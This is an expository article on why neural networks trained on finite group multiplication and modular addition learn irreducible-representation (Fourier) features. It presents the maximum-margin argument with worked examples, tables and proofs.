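# Maximum-margin explanations of the features networks learn for finite group multiplication

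## Group multiplication as a learning task, irreducible representations and margins

A group is a set with a rule for multiplying any two of its elements. Groups are the standard mathematical description of symmetry. For example, the rotations of a polygon form a group, and so do the ways of reordering a deck of cards. A finite group has a finite multiplication table, so a neural network can learn the table as a classification problem, taking two elements $a$ and $b$ as input and predicting their product $ab$. This problem has become a common test bed in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what computation the network carries out. Mathematicians know the structure of groups in great detail, so researchers have something definite to compare the weights with.

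Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks trained on multiplication in several groups had weights consisting almost entirely of *irreducible representations*, although nobody had built these into the training setup. Irreducible representations are matrix-valued functions on a group, and they play roughly the role for groups that pure frequencies play for sound. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proposed that they appear because neurons of this kind give the largest *margin* possible for weights of a given size. The margin is the gap between the network's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. Stating the claim exactly requires some group theory and a precise definition of "size".

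### Groups, conjugacy classes and cosets

Multiplication in a group must be associative, so that $(ab)c = a(bc)$. The group must also have an identity element $e$, which leaves every element unchanged under multiplication, and an inverse $g^{-1}$ for every element $g$, so that $gg^{-1} = g^{-1}g = e$. The products $ab$ and $ba$ can differ. Groups in which they are always equal are called commutative, or abelian, and the basic example is the cyclic group $C_n$, the integers modulo $n$ under addition.

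The smallest group in which the order of multiplication matters is $S_3$, the six permutations of three objects. Here $(12)$ is the swap of objects 1 and 2, and $(123)$ is the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. $S_3$ consists of the identity $e$, the swaps $(12)$, $(13)$ and $(23)$, and the cycles $(123)$ and $(132)$. A product $gh$ means "do $h$, then $g$", so $(12)(23) = (123)$, while $(23)(12) = (132)$.

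Two elements are conjugate if some $h$ turns one into the other by $g \mapsto hgh^{-1}$. For permutations, conjugation relabels the objects. For example, conjugating $(12)$ by $(23)$ gives $(13)$, the same swap with 2 replaced by 3. All the elements conjugate to a given element form its *conjugacy class*. $S_3$ has three classes: the identity alone, the three swaps, and the two cycles. In a commutative group $hgh^{-1} = g$, so each element is in a class by itself.

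A *subgroup* is a subset that is itself a group, such as $H = \{e, (12)\}$, the permutations that leave object 3 in place. Multiplying every element of $H$ by an element $g$ on the left gives the *left coset* $gH$, and multiplying on the right gives the *right coset* $Hg$. The left cosets of $H$ are $H$ itself, $\{(13), (123)\}$ and $\{(23), (132)\}$, and each contains the permutations that send object 3 to a particular place. The right cosets are $H$, $\{(13), (132)\}$ and $\{(23), (123)\}$, and each contains the permutations that send a particular object to place 3. A subgroup is *normal* if its left and right cosets are the same, as they are for the even permutations $\{e, (123), (132)\}$, whose only other coset is the set of swaps.

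Even when a subgroup is not normal, each of its left cosets is also a right coset of a conjugate subgroup. For example, conjugating $H$ by $(13)$ gives the subgroup $\{e, (23)\}$, which fixes object 1 instead of object 3, and the left coset $\{(13), (123)\}$ of $H$ is also a right coset of this conjugate subgroup. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, base their account of trained networks on such shared cosets.

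### The task and the two kinds of network

In the *group multiplication task*, the network receives $a$ and $b$ as one-hot vectors, lists of $|G|$ numbers with a 1 in the element's position and 0 elsewhere. It returns $|G|$ scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer $c$, and predicts the candidate with the highest score. $S_3$ gives 36 input pairs. Most of the experiments use $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400.

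The theorems concern a *quadratic network* with one hidden layer. Its logit for $c$ is

$$f(a,b)_c = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c),$$

where neuron $i$ has three weight vectors $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$, each with one entry per group element. Since the inputs are one-hot, the network simply looks up the entry for $a$ in $u_i$ and the entry for $b$ in $v_i$. A weight vector is therefore the same thing as a function on the group, which is what lets group theory in. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyse the same architecture and explain why $u$ and $v$ have to be separate: a network that treated its two inputs alike could not tell $ab$ from $ba$.

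Expanding the square gives three terms, $u(a)^2$, $v(b)^2$ and $2u(a)v(b)$, each multiplied by $w(c)$. Only the last term depends on both inputs, so only it can carry information about the product. Adding a second neuron with weights $u$, $-v$, $-w$ cancels the other two terms, and the pair contributes $4u(a)v(b)w(c)$.

The same trick lets a network memorize the whole multiplication table. For each of the $|G|^2$ entries, Morwani and colleagues take such a pair of neurons and let $u$ mark the first input, $v$ the second and $w$ the product. The resulting $2|G|^2$ neurons, 72 for $S_3$, get every answer right, and the construction works for any table, whether or not it belongs to a group. So a network's ability to multiply correctly cannot explain why its weights have group structure.

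The empirical studies mostly use a nonlinearity other than the square. Chughtai and colleagues gave each input its own 256-dimensional embedding, joined the two embeddings and fed them to a hidden layer of 128 neurons without biases. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a final unembedding matrix turns the activations into logits. Because there is no nonlinearity between the embeddings and the hidden layer, their matrices can be multiplied together, and a neuron contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u(a) + v(b))\,w(c)$, which is the quadratic formula with a ReLU in place of the square. Stander and colleagues used the same design for $S_5$ and $S_6$.

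The training also differs, perhaps more than the formula does. Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network on 40% of the table and tested it on the rest, whereas the theorems assume training on the full table, which leaves no unseen entries. They also used weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Weight decay acts on the embedding and hidden matrices separately, so it penalizes a different quantity from the size of the combined vectors $u$ and $v$.

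### Irreps and how weight vectors split into them

A *representation* of $G$ assigns to each element $g$ an invertible matrix $R(g)$ so that $R(ab) = R(a)R(b)$. Its *dimension* $d_R$ is the size of the matrices. For example, $S_3$ has a representation of dimension 3 in which each permutation reorders the coordinates of a vector. Every reordering fixes the vector $(1,1,1)$ and maps the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero into itself. In a suitable basis, all six matrices are therefore block diagonal, with a $1\times1$ block and a $2\times2$ block.

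An *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*, allows no such split: the matrices share no invariant subspace except zero and the whole space. Maschke's theorem guarantees that any representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers is a sum of irreps, so they are the complete stock of parts. $S_3$ has three. The trivial irrep sends everything to 1. The sign irrep sends even permutations to 1 and swaps to $-1$. The standard irrep is the $2\times2$ block from the previous paragraph, and one can picture it as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3. In the coordinates of the lecture notes *Introduction to representation theory* (2009),

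$$R((12)) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R((123)) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

a reflection and a rotation by 120 degrees. Products of these two give the other four matrices.

The *character* of a representation is the trace of its matrices, $\chi_R(g) = \operatorname{tr} R(g)$. Conjugation does not change a trace, so the character takes one value on each conjugacy class, and a small table holds all the characters of a group:

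| Irrep of $S_3$ | $e$ (1 element) | swaps (3 elements) | cycles (2 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The table is square because a finite group has as many irreps over the complex numbers as conjugacy classes. Its first column lists the dimensions, and their squares add up to the size of the group, $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. $S_5$ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120.

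Characters matter for the task because, as Chughtai and colleagues recall, $\chi_R(g)$ never exceeds $d_R$ and equals it only when $R(g)$ is the identity matrix. If a network's logit for $c$ is $\chi_R(abc^{-1})$, the right answer $c = ab$ therefore gets the top score, though for some $R$ other answers tie with it. Under the standard irrep of $S_3$, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and two score $-1$. Under the sign irrep, three answers tie at 1 because every even permutation maps to 1. The standard irrep is *faithful*, meaning that it gives every element a different matrix, but the sign irrep is not.

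The sum of squares has a second use. An irrep of dimension $d_R$ has $d_R^2$ matrix entries, and each entry, followed across the whole group, is a vector of length $|G|$. Taken over all irreps, that makes $|G|$ vectors. Here they are for $S_3$:

| Vector | $e$ | $(123)$ | $(132)$ | $(12)$ | $(13)$ | $(23)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
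| standard, entry 1,1 | 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| standard, entry 1,2 | 0 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |
| standard, entry 2,1 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |
| standard, entry 2,2 | 1 | −½ | −½ | −1 | ½ | ½ |

Any two rows are orthogonal: multiply them entry by entry, add up, and the result is zero. The squared length of a row is $|G|/d_R$, so 6 for the first two and 3 for the others. Both facts hold for every finite group, with complex conjugates where the entries are complex, provided the matrices preserve lengths, and one can always choose coordinates in which they do. Six orthogonal vectors in a six-dimensional space form a basis. Hence every weight vector $u$ has exactly one decomposition

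$$u(g) = \sum_R \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{R,ij}\, R(g)_{ij},$$

and the coefficients for one irrep form a $d_R \times d_R$ matrix $\alpha_R$.

The vector that marks the identity, with 1 at $e$ and 0 elsewhere, is the kind of weight the memorizing network uses, and it has components in all three irreps. The vector that marks the subgroup $H = \{e,(12)\}$ equals one third of the trivial row plus two thirds of the row for entry 1,1. So a vector that marks a subgroup can lie entirely inside one irrep, apart from a constant. Such weights can be described in terms of either cosets or irreps, which is part of why trained networks are hard to interpret unambiguously.

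In a *single-representation neuron*, $u$, $v$ and $w$ all lie in the span of the matrix entries of one irrep. A *rank-one neuron* is a single-representation neuron whose three coefficient matrices each have rank one. In that case $u(g) = x^{\top}R(g)\,y$ for two fixed vectors $x$ and $y$, so $u(g)$ is the inner product of $x$ with $y$ after $y$ is transformed by the matrix of $g$. The rank condition adds no restriction for one-dimensional irreps, but in dimension 4 or 5 it rules out most of the available weights.

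Cyclic groups are commutative, so over the complex numbers the $n$ irreps of $C_n$ all have dimension one. They are the functions $m \mapsto e^{2\pi i k m/n}$ for $k = 0, \dots, n-1$. These are the Fourier frequencies, and the decomposition above becomes the discrete Fourier transform. Network weights are real, however, so the frequencies $k$ and $n-k$ must be combined into $2\times2$ rotation matrices with entries $\cos(2\pi km/n)$ and $\pm\sin(2\pi km/n)$. Only two of the four entries in such a matrix are independent, so the count of $d_R^2$ vectors per irrep fails. The count holds for groups like $S_n$, where every complex irrep can be written with real matrices. Morwani and colleagues therefore prove one margin theorem for modular addition and a separate one for groups with real representations.

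### Margins and the limit of weak regularization

For a single input pair, the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the largest wrong logit. The network's margin is the smallest such margin over all input pairs. This number means little on its own, because larger weights can inflate it. Each neuron in the quadratic network contributes a product of three weights, so doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by eight. In general, scaling the weights by $\lambda$ scales the output by $\lambda^3$, so the network is *homogeneous* of degree 3. The *normalized margin* corrects for this by rescaling the weights to norm 1, which for this network means dividing the margin by the cube of the norm.

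That leaves the choice of norm. Morwani and colleagues use the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\|u_i\|^2 + \|v_i\|^2 + \|w_i\|^2\big)^{3/2}\Big)^{1/3},$$

the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean norms of the neurons. The exponent 3 matches the degree of the network. Split one neuron into two identical copies, each scaled so that together they produce the old output, and the $L_{2,3}$ norm stays where it was. The ordinary sum of squared weights would go up by 26%, so ordinary weight decay favours a few large neurons over many small ones. The $L_{2,3}$ norm is indifferent, and the proofs use that freedom to combine optimal neurons in whatever proportions they need. The choice is a mathematical convenience, and whether the results carry over to networks with ordinary weight decay is an empirical matter.

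$S_3$ is small enough to work out by hand. We can compare three quadratic networks that each compute the full multiplication table correctly. The first memorizes the table, with $u$, $v$ and $w$ scaled to equal length. The second has the standard character $\chi(abc^{-1})$ as its logits, and the third adds half the sign character to those logits.

| Network for $S_3$ | Neurons | Margin | Cubed $L_{2,3}$ norm | Normalized margin |
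|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorizing | 72 | 1 | 93.5 | 0.0107 |
| standard irrep only | 16 | 2 | 108 | 0.0185 |
| standard plus half sign | 18 | 3 | 127.1 | 0.0236 |

The neurons built from irreps achieve a much larger margin per unit of weight than memorization does. The sign irrep cannot solve the task alone, but it helps by lowering the scores of the swaps until all five wrong answers have the same score. The last figure is the maximum for $S_3$, according to the theorem that Morwani and colleagues prove for groups with real representations.

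A table of optimal values would be idle if training had no tendency towards them. The link comes from Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*. They consider the objective

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = \text{average cross-entropy} + \lambda\|\theta\|^r ,$$

where the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Suppose the network is homogeneous and some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly with a positive margin. Then, for any norm and any fixed $r > 0$, the normalized margin of the global minimum of $L_\lambda$ converges to the largest possible normalized margin as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Wei and colleagues state the theorem for two classes and extend it to many.

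The reason is easiest to see in their rough approximation of the objective, which for a network of degree 3 is $\exp(-\|\theta\|^3\gamma) + \lambda\|\theta\|^r$, where $\gamma$ is the normalized margin. When $\lambda$ is tiny, large weights add almost nothing to the objective, so the minimum occurs at a large norm, where small differences in $\gamma$ produce large differences in loss. If the last two networks in the table have a norm of 10, the gaps between right and wrong answers are about 18.5 and 23.6, and the cross-entropy of the network with only the standard irrep is roughly a hundred times that of the other. At a norm of 1, the two losses would be almost the same.

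The theorem concerns global minima in the limit as regularization goes to zero, and actual training reaches neither the minima nor the limit. Regularization is always positive in practice, though it can be very weak. Morwani and colleagues used a coefficient of $10^{-7}$ for $S_3$, and they had to keep doubling the learning rate, from 0.05 to over 1,600, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls. Positive regularization is probably the less serious of the two gaps, since Wei and colleagues also show that an approximate minimum has an approximately maximal margin.

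It is harder to show that gradient descent gets near the global minimum at all. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy version of it does so for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but their result assumes neurons of degree 2, and the quadratic network's neurons have degree 3. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that in training without a regularizer, once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights tends towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Such a point need not be the global maximum, as Morwani and colleagues acknowledge, and the margin is the one for the Euclidean norm. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend this work to networks that are not homogeneous, again provided that training starts from a sufficiently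 small loss. For the quadratic network, then, theory identifies the best solution, but experiments are needed to check that training reaches it.

### What the rival accounts disagree about

Researchers have tried to explain both why trained weights have the structure they do and what the network computes with them. In the margin account, the structure follows from the optimum, regardless of how training reaches it. He and colleagues instead derive the structure from the training dynamics. They prove that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, drives each randomly initialized quadratic neuron to a single irrep with rank-one coefficients. Chughtai and colleagues think the irreps are there because the network multiplies the matrices $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ and compares the result with $R(c)$. Stander and colleagues trained the same ReLU architecture on the same group,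 $S_5$, and concluded that its neurons respond to cosets, which the network combines to identify the product. An explanation based on the optimum could be compatible with either description of the computation, but the two descriptions compete and imply different behavior in individual neurons.

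## The margin argument for modular addition

Modular addition is the group multiplication task for the cyclic group $C_p$, where the "product" of $a$ and $b$ is their sum modulo $p$. It is the simplest case of the margin argument, because every irrep is just a frequency. For an odd prime $p$ and a quadratic network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, Morwani and colleagues prove that the largest possible normalized margin on the full table of $p^2$ sums is

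$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}.$$

Their theorem also describes every network that reaches this value. In each neuron the three weight vectors are cosines of one frequency $\zeta$ with a common amplitude $\lambda$,

$$u(a)=\lambda\cos\Big(\theta_u+\frac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\Big),\quad v(b)=\lambda\cos\Big(\theta_v+\frac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\Big),\quad w(c)=\lambda\cos\Big(\theta_w+\frac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\Big),$$

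and the phases satisfy $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$. Each frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one neuron. (Frequencies $\zeta$ and $p-\zeta$ count as one.)

The proof consists of writing down a good network and then verifying that no other network can do better.

### Certificate pairs

The margin of a network is a minimum over inputs, which makes it awkward to maximize directly. Averages are easier. Write $g(\theta;a,b)$ for the margin of the network $\theta$ on the input $(a,b)$, and let $q$ be any probability distribution over inputs. A minimum never exceeds an average, so every network $\theta$ of norm at most 1 satisfies

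$$\min_{a,b}\, g(\theta;a,b)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(\theta;a,b)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(\theta';a,b)\big],$$

where $\theta'$ also ranges over networks of norm at most 1. The right-hand side no longer depends on $\theta$. Any distribution $q$, however badly chosen, therefore gives an upper bound on the maximum margin.

This is an instance of the max–min inequality. In a game where one player picks the network to maximize the average margin and an opponent picks the distribution to minimize it, moving second is never a disadvantage. Minimax theorems give conditions under which the order doesn't matter, but the usual ones require a kind of convexity that a function cubic in the weights does not have. So Morwani and colleagues exhibit a solution to this particular game instead of using a general theorem.

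They look for a network $\theta^*$ and a distribution $q^*$ that are optimal against each other, meaning that $q^*$ puts weight only on inputs where $\theta^*$ has its smallest margin, and no network has a larger average margin under $q^*$ than $\theta^*$ has. Both inequalities above then become equalities, so the margin of $\theta^*$ equals the upper bound. Such a *certificate pair* proves that $\theta^*$ is optimal, regardless of how the pair was found.

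The natural guess for $q^*$ in modular addition is the uniform distribution, because all entries of the addition table are equivalent by symmetry. If $q^*$ is uniform, $\theta^*$ must have the same margin on all $p^2$ inputs.

### The class-weighted margin

Averaging over inputs leaves one obstacle. The margin on a single input still contains a maximum over wrong answers, and a maximum does not split into one term per neuron. The case $p=5$ shows the problem. Suppose one group of neurons produces the logits $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/5)$ and another group produces the same expression with frequency 2:

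| $c-(a+b)$ modulo 5 | 0 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequency 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| frequency 2 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| sum | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each group alone has a margin of $1-0.309=0.691$. Together they have a margin of 2.5, far more than twice that, because their highest wrong logits belong to different answers and partly cancel. Looking for neurons with large individual margins therefore cannot find the best network.

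Morwani and colleagues replace the largest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The resulting *class-weighted margin* is linear in the logits, so the network's class-weighted margin is the sum of its neurons' class-weighted margins. With equal weights of $1/4$, each row of the table has a class-weighted margin of $1-(-0.25)=1.25$. The two add up to 2.5, which is also the true margin of the sum.

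An average is never larger than a maximum, so the class-weighted margin $g'$ is always at least as large as the true margin $g$. Maximizing it could therefore reward a network whose true margin is poor. Morwani and colleagues rule this out with one extra condition. On every input that $q^*$ gives weight to, the wrong answers with positive class weight must all tie for the highest wrong logit of $\theta^*$. Then $g'=g$ for $\theta^*$, and if $\theta^*$ maximizes the average of $g'$, any other network $\theta$ satisfies

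$$\mathbb{E}[g(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}[g'(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}[g'(\theta^*)]=\mathbb{E}[g(\theta^*)].$$

So $\theta^*$ also maximizes the average true margin. The last row of the table meets the condition because all four wrong answers tie.

The same chain of inequalities shows that a single certificate pair constrains every maximum-margin network. Let $\hat\theta$ be any other network with margin $\gamma^*$. Its margin is at least $\gamma^*$ on every input, so its average class-weighted margin is also at least $\gamma^*$. No network can exceed that average, so all the inequalities must be equalities. Hence $\hat\theta$ also maximizes the average class-weighted margin, and on every input in the support of $q^*$, its true margin is exactly $\gamma^*$ and the wrong answers with positive weight tie.

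### Why the norm has exponent 3

Let $n_i$ be the Euclidean norm of all the weights of neuron $i$. The neuron's output is homogeneous of degree 3 in its weights, so its average class-weighted margin is $n_i^3$ times that of the same neuron rescaled to norm 1. If $\beta$ is the largest average class-weighted margin that a neuron of norm 1 can have, the network's is at most $\beta\sum_i n_i^3$. The network reaches this bound only if every neuron with nonzero weights is a rescaled optimal neuron.

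The $L_{2,3}$ constraint is $\sum_i n_i^3\le 1$, so the bound becomes $\beta$. Any mixture of optimal neurons reaches this bound if their cubed norms add up to 1. We can then choose the mixture so that every input has the same margin and all of its wrong answers get the same score.

Any other exponent removes this freedom. Suppose the constraint were $\sum_i n_i^r\le 1$. For $r<3$, which includes the Euclidean norm at $r=2$, the sum of cubes is largest when only one neuron has nonzero norm. A single quadratic neuron cannot solve the task, because its activation $(u(a)+v(b))^2$ is never negative, so it ranks the candidates by $w(c)$ in the same order for every input, except inputs where all logits are zero. The upper bound $\beta$ still holds, but no network attains it, so it cannot certify an optimum. The method therefore does not determine the optimum under the Euclidean norm. For $r>3$,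 the bound forces all neurons to have equal norms.

### The best single neuron

What remains is to find $\beta$ and the neurons that reach it. Under the uniform distribution and equal class weights $1/(p-1)$, the average class-weighted margin of one neuron is

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big[\big(u(a)+v(b)\big)^2\big(w(a+b)-\bar w\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the entries of $w$. Expand the square and take the term with $u(a)^2$. For a fixed $a$, the sum $a+b$ runs through all residues as $b$ does, so $w(a+b)-\bar w$ averages to zero. The term with $v(b)^2$ vanishes for the same reason, and only the cross term $2u(a)v(b)$ survives.

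Now write the weight vectors in terms of their Fourier coefficients, $\hat u(j)=\sum_k u(k)e^{-2\pi i jk/p}$. The product $u(a)v(b)w(a+b)$ turns into a triple sum over frequencies $j$, $k$ and $\ell$. Averaging over $a$ removes every term except those with $\ell=-j$, and averaging over $b$ leaves only $\ell=-k$. The mean $\bar w$ accounts for frequency zero. The result is

$$\frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{p-1}\hat w(-j)\,\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j).$$

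So a neuron gains nothing from a frequency unless $u$, $v$ and $w$ all contain it.

The weights are real, so the coefficients at $j$ and $-j$ are complex conjugates. Combining the two terms gives

$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{1\le j\le (p-1)/2}\cos\big(\theta_u(j)+\theta_v(j)-\theta_w(j)\big)\,\big|\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(j)\big|,$$

where the angles are the phases of the coefficients. By Plancherel's theorem, the constraint $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2\le 1$ limits the squared sizes of the coefficients to a total of $p$ and leaves the phases alone. Aligning the phases costs nothing, and an optimal neuron must therefore have $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ wherever its coefficients are nonzero.

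Only the sizes remain to be chosen. Let $z(j)=|\hat u(j)|^2+|\hat v(j)|^2+|\hat w(j)|^2$. For a given $z(j)$, the product of the three sizes is at most $(z(j)/3)^{3/2}$, with equality only if they are equal. We therefore maximize $\sum_j z(j)^{3/2}$ while the $z(j)$ add up to at most $p/2$. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the sum is largest only when all the mass is on one frequency. With an exponent of exactly 1, every division of the mass would be equally good. The solution is thus sparse in Fourier space because the margin is cubic in the weights while the norm constraint is quadratic.

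A neuron that splits its squared norm equally between two frequencies reaches $2\cdot(1/2)^{3/2}\approx 71\%$ of the best value, and even a 90–10 split reaches only about 89%.

With everything on one frequency, $z=p/2$ and the value is

$$\beta=\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\Big(\frac{p}{6}\Big)^{3/2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

Inverting the Fourier transform gives the theorem's three cosines, each with amplitude $\lambda=\sqrt{2/(3p)}$ for a neuron of norm 1. For $p=5$, the amplitude is about 0.365 and $\beta$ is about 0.0304.

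*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) uses a related optimization in its analysis of training dynamics. For quadratic networks on modular addition, it maximizes a "utility" over neurons of fixed norm and finds that gradient ascent on this utility ends at a single frequency from almost every starting point.

### Eight neurons for each frequency

So far $\beta$ is only an upper bound on the margin. To show that a network attains it, Morwani and colleagues combine optimal neurons so that they compute $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$. Writing $\cos_\zeta(x)$ for $\cos(2\pi\zeta x/p)$, and $\sin_\zeta$ likewise, the addition formulas split this function into four products. A pair of neurons can implement each product, with the unwanted squares cancelling inside the pair:

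| Product | Phases $(\theta_u,\theta_v,\theta_w)$ of the two neurons, in degrees |
|---|---|
| $\cos_\zeta(a)\cos_\zeta(b)\cos_\zeta(c)$ | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 180, 180) |
| $-\sin_\zeta(a)\sin_\zeta(b)\cos_\zeta(c)$ | (90, −90, 0) and (90, 90, 180) |
| $\sin_\zeta(a)\cos_\zeta(b)\sin_\zeta(c)$ | (−90, 0, −90) and (−90, 180, 90) |
| $\cos_\zeta(a)\sin_\zeta(b)\sin_\zeta(c)$ | (0, −90, −90) and (0, 90, 90) |

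In all eight neurons, the first two phases add up to the third, as optimality requires. If the cosines have amplitude 1, the eight neurons together contribute $4\cos_\zeta(a+b-c)$.

The network has eight neurons for each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, or $4(p-1)$ in total. The cosines, summed over all frequencies, equal $(p-1)/2$ for the right answer and $-1/2$ for every wrong one. (The published proof has 0 in place of $-1/2$, but only a gap of $p/2$ agrees with the stated margin.) Every input has the same margin, so the uniform distribution is optimal against this network. All wrong answers get the same output, so the class-weighted margin equals the true margin. This completes the certificate, so $\gamma^*=\beta$.

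For $p=5$, the network has 16 neurons. With amplitude 1, its logits are 8 for the right answer and −2 for each wrong answer, so the margin is 10. A cosine of amplitude 1 has squared length $5/2$ over the five residues, so each neuron has a squared norm of 7.5 and a cubed norm of about 20.54. The cubed $L_{2,3}$ norm of the network is then about 328.6. The ratio of the margin to this cubed norm is $10/328.6\approx 0.0304$, which matches the formula.

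Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already given explicit periodic weights that let a quadratic network solve modular addition, and the eight-neuron construction is a special case of that scheme. The margin argument further shows that no weights of the same norm achieve a larger margin.

The width of $4(p-1)$ is sufficient but not necessary. Li, Liang and colleagues (*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, 2024) apply the same method to sums of $k$ numbers, with neurons that raise their input to the $k$-th power and an $L_{2,k+1}$ norm to match the new degree. They use $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, which is $4(p-1)$ for $k=2$, and remark that the bound may not be the tightest. For two inputs, six neurons per frequency suffice if neuron $j$, for $j=0,\dots,5$, has phases of $60j$, $240j$ and $300j$ degrees. All the unwanted terms cancel, the six neurons contribute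 $3\cos_\zeta(a+b-c)$, and the normalized margin is again $\gamma^*$. A network of width $3(p-1)$ can therefore reach the maximum.

### Why every frequency must occur

The construction uses all frequencies, but another optimal network might conceivably manage with fewer. The ties rule this out. In any maximum-margin network, all wrong answers to a given input have the same logit, and the right answer exceeds it by $\gamma^*$. The logits must therefore have the form

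$$f(a,b)_c=F(a,b)+\gamma^*\,\mathbf 1[c=a+b]$$

for some function $F$ that does not depend on $c$.

We take the Fourier transform of this in all three variables and consider the coefficient at $(j,j,-j)$ with $j\neq 0$. $F$ contributes nothing because it is constant in $c$. The indicator contributes $\gamma^*p^2$, which is positive, so the neurons must contribute that amount. In a neuron of frequency $\zeta$, the term $u(a)^2w(c)$ is constant in $b$ and $v(b)^2w(c)$ is constant in $a$, so neither contributes. The cross term $2u(a)v(b)w(c)$ contains only the frequencies $\pm\zeta$. Therefore only neurons of frequency $j$ can produce the coefficient at $(j,j,-j)$, and there must be at least one for every $j\neq 0$.

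The required coefficient is the same for all $j$. An optimal neuron of norm $n$ contributes $2n^3(p/6)^{3/2}$ at its own frequency, so the cubed norms of the neurons at each frequency must add up to $2/(p-1)$. An optimal network can reach this sum with many small neurons or a few large ones. For $p=5$, there are two frequencies, and the cubed norms at each add up to $1/2$.

### What the margin rules out

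The memorizing network of the previous section also computes modular addition perfectly, but its weights are not sparse in the Fourier basis. Its weight vectors are one-hot up to sign and scale, and the Fourier coefficients of a one-hot vector all have the same magnitude, so each neuron contains every frequency equally.

Dividing the squared norm equally among $K$ frequencies reduces a neuron's value by a factor of $\sqrt K$. A one-hot neuron's value is slightly lower still, because part of its norm is at frequency zero, which adds nothing to the value. The normalized margin of the memorizing network is therefore $2/(3\sqrt3\,p^2)$, smaller than the maximum by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{p/2}$. The table compares the memorizing network with the optimal network and with a network that has only the eight neurons for one frequency. All three are correct on every input.

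| $p$ | All frequencies, $4(p-1)$ neurons | One frequency, 8 neurons | Memorizing, $2p^2$ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0304 | 0.0168 | 0.0154 |
| 7 | 0.0171 | 0.0055 | 0.0079 |
| 71 | 0.000461 | 0.0000018 | 0.000076 |

Perhaps surprisingly, a network with a single frequency (middle column) has a smaller margin than plain memorization from $p=7$ on, because the nearest wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/p)$, almost as much as the right one. A large margin requires each neuron to use a single frequency and the network to include all frequencies, so that their contributions to the wrong answers' scores cancel.

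Morwani and colleagues say that training does not reach memorizing solutions because their margin is lower, but the theorem shows only that these solutions are not maximum-margin networks. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, for quadratic networks trained with a squared loss on commutative groups. Perfect memorization is also a global solution in that setting, but weight decay biases training towards simpler ones.

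The theorem also depends on the network being wide enough to solve the task. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studies a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay. For every prime $p\ge5$, there is a positive probability of drawing starting weights from which the neuron's weights converge to a direction that is not confined to one frequency. In the basic example, the neuron starts out active on one table entry and switches off after a finite time, after which its weights stay fixed with their Fourier energy spread equally over all frequencies. Training one neuron therefore does not always favor a single frequency. This result is consistent with the margin theorem because one neuron cannot classify the table and so has no positive margin to maximize.

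The choice of activation function also matters. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, note that ReLU networks trained on this task develop periodic weights but have no known explicit solution like the one for quadratic networks, so they use the quadratic solution as a template for the ReLU case.

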